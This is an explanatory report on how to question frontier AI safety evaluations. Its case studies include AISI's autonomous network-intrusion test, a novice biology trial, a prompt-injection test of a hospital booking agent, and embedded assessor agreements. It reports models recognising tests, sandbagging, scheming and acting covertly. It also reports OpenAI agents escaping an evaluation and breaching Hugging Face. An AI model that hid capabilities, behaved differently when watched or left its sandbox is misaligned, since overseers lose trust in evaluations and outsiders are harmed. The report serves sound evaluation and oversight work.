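To assess misuse risk, testers have to get at least as much out of the model as a likely attacker would. In an AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined one part of this, the computing time a model gets for each task. They tested six frontier models on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual, and let the models summarise earlier work when they ran short of space and submit new answers after a failure.

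| Benchmark | Largest usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
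| HealthBench (medical advice; points on its own scale) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

They also analysed earlier hacking tests, in which all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The final scores therefore depend partly on where the testers stopped. If scores stop rising as the token budget grows, as they did for medical advice, the testers have better grounds for saying that a larger budget would not help. But scores can also level off because the tools or time limits were poor, and McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that a determined attacker could improve on.

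Feedback also increased the gain from resubmitting answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they did not. Hackers often get such feedback, for example by seeing whether a stolen password works. A test that allows one attempt and gives no feedback may therefore underestimate what a model could do for a hacker.

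*Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a test configuration unless it describes how the capabilities were elicited. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds, together with the test conditions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a policy in which the developer promises to match elicitation to the resources of the attackers in its threat model. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this criterion but found that the developer had not specified those resources. An assessor needs figures. If the threat is a gang with $50,000 and three months, testers who spent $2,000 and a week can't say what the gang would achieve.

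### The model did not behave differently because it was being tested

A model that recognises a test may hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also follow rules in the test that it would break in real use.

Frontier models can often recognise tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored their company's older ones. The study did not measure whether models consider unprompted that they might be in a test, or whether they act on it.

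The evidence on whether models act on a suspicion that they are being tested is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), AI models controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. In one episode, a model suspected that it was in a simulation where refusing might be correct, but carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

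Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's expressed awareness of tests made it misbehave more in some scenarios. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), other researchers found that the size and even the direction of such effects varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. An assessor therefore needs evidence about the particular model and behaviour, and can't assume that the problem is either negligible or severe.

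Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the gap. Let P_T be how often the behaviour occurs when a task looks like a test, and P_D how often it occurs when the same task looks like real use. The "evaluation differential" is

ED = P_T − P_D

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of real cases. Suppose other experiments suggest that test conditions reduce scheming by 20 percentage points, so ED = −0.20. The real rate is then 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, or 25%, which is above the 10% limit even though the test result was below it.

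More tests of the same kind won't reveal this gap, and neither will an average over test-like and realistic settings. Over an equal mix of the two, a model that never misbehaves in tests but always does in real use would score 50%, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

To estimate ED, Vishwarupe and colleagues would rerun the same tasks in a setting that looks like ordinary use, then remove suspected cues one by one to see which affect the behaviour. If the gap between the two settings is large, the developer has to narrow its claim. It can still say that the model is capable of the behaviour, because the test showed that, but not that the model does it in, say, 5% of real cases. If nobody can build a realistic version of the task, the question stays open. Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied the method only to published incidents, so nobody yet knows how well it works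 in a live audit.

Testers can also look for suspicion in the model's written reasoning, but they will miss any that it doesn't write down. More generally, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes several ways models could become harder to oversee as they improve.

Apollo Research showed a good way to respond when this assumption fails. In January 2026 it tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic published a statement, endorsed by Apollo, that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

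### The tested system is the deployed one

Customers may use a different version of the model than testers saw, or the same version with different tools, filters and permissions. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 acted covertly in 2.46% of runs, averaged over 24 test environments. A "helpful-only" version, trained to assist without the usual refusals, did so in 28.36%. The lower rate is more relevant to ordinary customers, though the higher one may be closer to how the model would behave if someone removed its safety training.

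Anyone can modify a model with open weights, so tests of the released version may not apply to the versions people use. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta for testing whether Llama 3 complied with harmful requests without accounting for how cheaply users could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

Small differences between versions can matter too. AISI found that only the later version of Claude Mythos Preview solved both of AISI's practice networks. Developers often give outside testers an early version because they want the results before release. An assessor then needs to know what changed afterwards and which tests the developer repeated. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which avoids part of this problem.

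Deployment also includes use inside the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time. An assessment limited to released models would have missed any stronger models those companies were using internally.

A developer may also rely on its assessment of an earlier model. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons partly from Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This approach sensibly avoids repeating work, but any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment could carry over to Opus 5. The assessor should trace the argument back to the last full set of tests and check whether the assumptions behind those tests still hold.

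### Warning signs appear early enough to act on

Developers who test for a weaker "precursor" ability assume that a model will acquire it well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a single improvement in training could produce both at once. Better tools could also give an existing model both abilities at once. And a model might be able to cause the harm in a way that doesn't require the precursor.

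Even if abilities grow smoothly, the warning level has to allow for delay. Suppose a company tests every three months and needs another two months to add safeguards. In the worst case, the model crosses the warning level just after a test, and five months pass before the safeguards are ready. At the pace AISI gave for hacking tasks in February 2026, the relevant ability would slightly more than double in that time. The company would therefore have to set the warning level below half the dangerous level, and lower still for models that improve faster than the trend.

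METR's forecast for OpenAI's models shows how hard it is to build a track record. In November 2025, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It concluded that, without an unexpected breakthrough, the horizon would probably stay below 20 hours over the following six months, too low for the dangers it was studying. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, but the confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours was too wide to show whether that model was still below 20 hours.

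### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose all the assumptions hold and the model never succeeds in the test. Its real success rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

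p ≈ 3/n

With no successes in 60 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/60, or 5%, so the result is compatible with 50,000 successes in a million attempts. If the true rate were 1%, testers would still see no successes in 60 attempts more than half the time. An attacker can also keep trying, and at a success rate of 5%, 60 attempts would give them a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

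The formula requires independent attempts, but testers often run the same task several times. If the 60 attempts were ten tasks run six times each, and the model always got the same result on a given task, the testers would have only ten independent observations. The exact upper bound would then be about 26%.

The attempts also have to be representative of real use, and a larger sample doesn't help if they aren't. A model that withstands a million easy attacks may still fail against a difficult one. Similarly, if the model behaves better in tests than in real use, 3/n is a bound only on P_T, and P_D could be far higher.

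### A procedure for questioning an evaluation

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's appointment-booking agent reports that it sent the agent 60 emails containing hidden requests for patient data and that no data leaked. An assessor can question this result in six steps.

1. **State the conclusion as a claim that could be false.** "The agent is secure" is too vague. A better claim is: "As installed at this hospital, the agent leaks patient data in response to fewer than one in 1,000 malicious emails." The supplier's test already falls short of this, because it would take about 3,000 clean, independent attempts to bring the upper bound down to one in 1,000.
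2. **List what must be true.** Strangers must have no other easy way to reach the agent, such as a calendar invitation. The test emails must be at least as cunning as real ones. The agent must behave the same way in a test mailbox and a real one, and the hospital must receive the version that the supplier tested. Someone must also notice new kinds of attack before many patients' data leak.
3. **Ask what would show each item to be false.** The assessor should write this down before reading the supplier's evidence, which may otherwise make a weak test look sufficient. For example, if a skilled tester gets data out within a day, the supplier's 60 emails were too easy.
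4. **Check the evidence.** The assessor should ask for original records as well as summaries, and read some of the attempts in full.
5. **Decide what follows if evidence is missing.** The hospital can ask for another test, accept a weaker claim, add a safeguard or refuse to buy. It should settle this before the sales deadline.
6. **Set the event that reopens the judgement.** The hospital might reassess the agent when the supplier changes the model, when it gains a new permission, when someone publishes a new attack that works on similar agents, or after six months if nothing else happens.

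The table lists a question to ask and a document to request for each assumption. The questions apply to frontier models as well as to products like the hospital's agent.

| Assumption | Question | Document to request |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model is complete | Which routes to harm did you leave out, and why? | The full list of routes considered, with the names and expertise of the people who reviewed it |
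| The proxy task tracks the danger | How could someone cause the harm even if the model fails this task? | A comparison of test and real conditions, plus a sample of failed and successful attempts |
| Elicitation was adequate | Whose skill, time and money did you try to match? | A log of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and budgets, with scores at each budget |
| Behaviour was the same outside the test | What happened when the same task looked like ordinary work? | Results from both settings, and every transcript in which the model mentions a test |
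| The tested system is the deployed one | What has changed since the test? | Version numbers, settings, permissions and a dated list of changes |
| Warnings come early enough | How long would you need to respond, and how much could the model improve in that time? | The testing schedule, the response plan and earlier forecasts with their outcomes |

For chemical and biological tests, developers and assessors can also use a reporting checklist called STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' own reports with this checklist. A complete report makes a test easier to judge, but a fully reported test can still be a poor one.

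Sometimes only the developer knows whether an assumption holds. For its GPT-5 evaluation, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that the answers made METR more confident in the results. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a table of its key assumptions beside OpenAI's assurances. These included that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's core results. METR stated that it had not verified the assurances and was assuming they were true. Readers can therefore see which parts of the conclusion depend on OpenAI's word, and METR would have to reconsider those parts if an assurance proved false.

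### What partial justification can support

Nobody can prove that a threat model is complete or that no better prompt exists. If assessors required full justification for every assumption, no evaluation would count as evidence of safety.

Small doubts about each assumption can add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs all six assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. To be 90% sure that all six hold, an assessor would need to be about 98% sure of each one if they are independent. These figures measure how well the test supports the conclusion, not how likely the system is to be safe, since a safe system can be given a badly designed test.

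But not every conclusion needs all six assumptions. To show that a model can do something dangerous, testers mainly have to check that it did the task without cheating. They don't need perfect elicitation, because better prompts could only make the result more worrying. Tests whose assumptions are only partly justified can therefore support a decision to add safeguards or delay a release, and the developer shouldn't be able to dismiss such a result because the testing was incomplete.

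Claims of safety need more evidence, but assessors may be able to establish a narrow one. To show that "amateurs with $1,000 will get little help from this version over the next three months", testers have to outdo amateurs, not a hostile state, and the developer can repeat the tests after three months. Combining different kinds of evidence also helps, because they are less likely to share a mistake. METR rejected much of Anthropic's argument about automated research but accepted the conclusion, because test results and experience with the model in use both supported it.

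A safeguard can also make an assumption unnecessary. If the hospital requires staff to approve every message that contains patient data, its security no longer depends entirely on the agent resisting every malicious email. The assessor then has to check that staff read the messages before approving them, which is easier than predicting what every stranger might write.

The objection is strongest against the claim that a highly capable model could not cause a catastrophe on its own. Testers can't learn such a model's limits by studying human attackers, and if they are wrong, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Barnett and Thiergart's demand that the assumptions be very likely to hold is reasonable for this claim, even though developers can't currently meet it. The same demand would be excessive for an appointment-booking agent whose mistakes staff can catch and correct.

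## Two evaluations and one testing failure, examined assumption by assumption

In the invented case of the hospital's booking agent, the supplier was careless. Real evaluations often have skilled testers who publish the limits of their work, but the same questions can still change what an assessor should conclude from the results.

### The UK's hacking test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest practice network, Zero Energy, without human help. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its defences, including signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The security company SpecterOps helped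 build the network, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had built a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but not into this one.

Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login for the company's systems. It had to take control of the Windows machines in the research department, and AISI did not tell it how.

| Model | Practice network | Successes | Median time and cost |
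|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used that time, but a typical run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to coverage that compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy, because breaking into a network is a different task from building one.

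The model succeeded in all 12 runs. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, the chance of that would be only about 5% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so its true rate is very probably at least 78%. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they can't be used to estimate how many real companies' networks the model could break into.

The April comparison suggests rapid progress. The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network with a planted attack route, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed 22 of them on average. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but can't say by how much, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from the two results.

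Anyone who concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended company on its own must assume that the model's safeguards, the company's security staff and the model's starting position don't affect the outcome.

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so it warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says it then launched the model with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help. To learn what an ordinary customer could do, testers would have to repeat the exercise with the released version while skilled people tried to get round its safeguards.

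Testing without safeguards is right for other threats, though. A thief who copied the weights could probably remove the safeguards. And if open-weight models stay only a few months behind the leading models in hacking ability, anyone may be able to download a model this capable by mid-2027.

Zero Energy had automated protection but no staff watching for attacks and responding to them. How much this matters depends on how well such staff would have responded. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which testers from CISA got into two organisations. A water facility quickly detected and blocked them, while a government organisation failed to act on its alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra might do badly against the water facility and well against the government organisation. A company that watches its alerts only in office hours is also at risk, because an attack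 that begins at 5 p.m. and takes the median 15.4 hours is over before 9 a.m.

AISI said in April that it would build practice networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Until it tests these models on one, assessors can't say whether the models would go undetected. AISI may learn something sooner by checking its existing runs for when the protection software raised its first alert and whether a competent team would have understood it.

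Because of a mistake in the router's settings, the models started in a better position than AISI intended and could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9 reports that AISI described this as "assumed compromise", meaning that the models began as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. The result is therefore evidence about what the models can do once inside a network, but gives little indication of whether they could get in.

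The mistake weakens the result less than it seems to. Attackers often get a foothold, as CISA's testers did at both organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the mistake alone did not make the network easy. Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or better prompts. AISI plans to test how much the mistake mattered with a new version of the network, in which some runs will start outside and others from a foothold.

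Zorz lists several other differences from a real company:

- AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although many real organisations are just as far behind.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. An attacker would have fewer ways in but also less to search through.

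The models were also held back by having no internet access and no human expert to steer them. Thesis9 quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The test supports only the narrower claim that GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards can, and usually will, take control of a small, hardened network when it starts from a foothold and nobody responds to alerts. That is still reason to act, because a company can no longer assume that good configuration will stop an intruder overnight while nobody is watching. The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The test supports that argument as far as internal defences go.

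The narrower claim also supports OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber rating, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its networks before. This is good evidence that they meet the second criterion, although the disabled Windows feature and the router mistake leave some doubt about how hardened the target was.

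The evidence for the first definition is weaker. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one set that uses real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. The "Critical" rating is still reasonable, because a model needs to meet only one of the two definitions and the main consequence of a mistaken rating is that OpenAI adds some extra safeguards.

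The test can't show that criminals are carrying out attacks like these. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Many of those attackers use cheap open models. Investigators' reports on real break-ins would be the best evidence of a change, particularly if investigators began to find attacks that required original research.

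### The trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting biology tasks without human guidance. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

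The tasks represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, an ability that could help someone build a biological weapon. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

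An assessor should check the trial's statistical power before accepting a developer's claim that this result proves AI does not help novices make viruses. Power is the chance that a trial would detect an effect of a given size if the effect were real. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. Far fewer people succeeded than they or the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted.

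With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The odds of success without AI were 5 to 71, a success rate of 6.6%. If AI doubled the odds to 10 to 71, the rate would rise to 12.3%. By the researchers' own calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting such a change. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to 17.4%, the chance of detecting it would still be only 73%. By the standard formula, the trial would have needed about 440 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting doubled odds.

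Almost everyone failed, the opposite of saturation, so the researchers couldn't tell whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The partial results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and those with AI who succeeded did so about six days sooner. People with AI also led at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because nobody can complete a later step without completing the earlier ones.

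Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on the core sequence by about 1.3, which would mean roughly 9 novices in 100 succeeding instead of 7. The plausible range for this multiplier was 0.7 to 2.4. Because they designed the analysis after seeing the results, it is better used for planning the next trial than as proof that AI helped.

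The tasks differ from a real attempt in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they never had to join the steps into one project. If AI is most useful for planning a project or setting up a laboratory, the trial would not have measured that help. But real novices would have to do this extra work, so many more of them might fail even with AI.

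The participants may also differ from likely attackers. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, whereas a group planning an attack might recruit someone who had worked in a laboratory for a year. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI may help trained people more, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer.

Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never sent a model a picture to analyse. A determined novice might put more effort into learning to use the models. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have changed the result. The researchers also arranged for the models to run without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology questions, so they can't explain the lack of a difference.

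The result is weakest as evidence about current models. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. By December 2026 the trial was more than 15 months old. Models often gave the AI group wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which was one thing that held the group back. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, and specialised biology tools have since reduced them.

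Better answers may not help as much with manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because keeping cells free of contamination is easier to learn by watching someone do it. We can't tell from this trial how much a newer model would help with such skills, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The trial's firmest finding is that few people in the AI group succeeded. Even allowing for chance, the true success rate with AI was probably below about 13%. So mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent in eight weeks, even in a laboratory equipped for them. An assessor can rely on that, but not on the stronger claim that the models gave no dangerous help. Assessors should not use either claim to approve a model released in late 2026.

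A new trial with current models could decide the matter if it had larger groups, more time and some participants with laboratory training. Its main measure could be progress through the steps, which would record partial help even when few people finish. But Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last session, and a developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait that long for a trial of it. The developer would have to rely on recent trials of earlier models and leave a margin for how much models have improved since.

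### OpenAI's cyber evaluation and the Hugging Face breach

Anyone who tests a model's hacking ability assumes that the model will stay inside the test environment, or that staff will notice and stop it before it does any harm. The list of six assumptions leaves this one out because it doesn't affect what a score means. The assumption was false in OpenAI's summer 2026 evaluation, where the model left the test environment and staff did not stop it before it harmed Hugging Face.

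| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
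| 19 July | Another internal alert goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives most of the July dates. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that it went to the police before it knew where the attack came from. OpenAI took 23 days from its June alert to work out what its agents had done. According to Axios, it later conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

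The incident shows that a hacking test can harm third parties, and that a monitoring tool is little use if nobody stops the test when it raises an alert. It doesn't show how often this happens, because outsiders don't know how many similar tests ended safely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. AISI's own tests with internet access switched on also proved unsafe.

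AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which made the test safer but less realistic, since a human attacker would be able to use the internet. Before testers allow internet access, they need evidence that they can contain the model. A separate team could try to escape the test environment, and testers could raise a false alarm during a rehearsal to check whether on-call staff stop the test. In October 2026, US agencies published voluntary guidance on securing test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

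Testers should also decide in advance what will make them stop. OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge an ambiguous alert while the evaluation was running. If they had been required to pause whenever an agent did something the test did not allow, and to restart only with approval from someone outside the team, they would probably have paused the evaluation on 27 June, 11 days before the main attack began.

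## Whether assessors have the access, skill and independence they need

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert that an outsider testing only the company's finished models would never have seen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work in their offices with access to some internal systems. These "embedded assessments" are the best evidence so far of what expert assessors can find out and what they can tell the public.

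### What assessors can check at each level of access

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models by querying them before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Queries can be enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous. Assessors need more than queries to show that it can't, or that the company's staff would notice if it did.

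| Access | What an assessor can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | Whether the public version does dangerous things, and whether its safeguards resist known tricks | Abilities that the safeguards conceal; stronger models in internal use |
| The model without safeguards, plus its written reasoning | What a thief could get out of it; whether it wrote that it suspected a test | Whether training encouraged the behaviour |
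| Earlier versions and training records | When a behaviour first appeared, and whether training rewarded it | What the company's agents do in everyday internal work |
| Monitoring logs, internal documents and conversations with staff | Whether monitoring covers every use, and what staff do after an alert | Anything the company did not record or does not show |

An assessor with more access has to take less on trust. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had not suppressed the relevant abilities. An assessor with the training records could look for signs of suppression.

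However, every outsider who holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to access public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Embedded assessors can use the company's own computers, so fewer secrets have to leave the company.

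### METR's access at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

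METR published its first big report from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), under less generous terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had begun this work in August, two months before the announcement, so later reports may follow the narrower redaction rules.

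Readers therefore know METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they can't check most of the reasoning. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its February and March pilot with four companies, METR had said that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Deeper access may explain the change, because the more an assessor's argument depends on trade secrets, the less of it the assessor can publish.

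### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI provides the internal resources it thinks the work needs.

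| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Apollo can report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but within that run |
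| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the assessors, in effect agrees too, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

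A narrow scope is enough to answer questions someone has already thought to ask. Transluce can learn a lot about OpenAI's alignment tests without reading the rest of the company's files. But nobody at OpenAI had planned for its agents to attack Hugging Face, and an assessor allowed to examine only one training run could miss a similar surprise. Assessors also have limited time. Transluce has six weeks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

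The condition on Apollo's interviews has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it. It can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

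Transluce's condition is harder to defend, because a company's most capable models may be unreleased. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management will read them. The public will not see the full findings, and neither will a regulator unless it has the power to demand them.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before the public hears about them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that an attacker could use at once, and security researchers have long worked this way. It makes less sense for a finding that a model is unsafe to release, because that finding is most useful before the release. An agreement could deal with both cases by setting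 a maximum delay that ends early if the company launches the model.

### How many people, and with what training

Anthropic's October update lists expertise as a requirement for evaluators, including knowledge of how evaluations can go wrong. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

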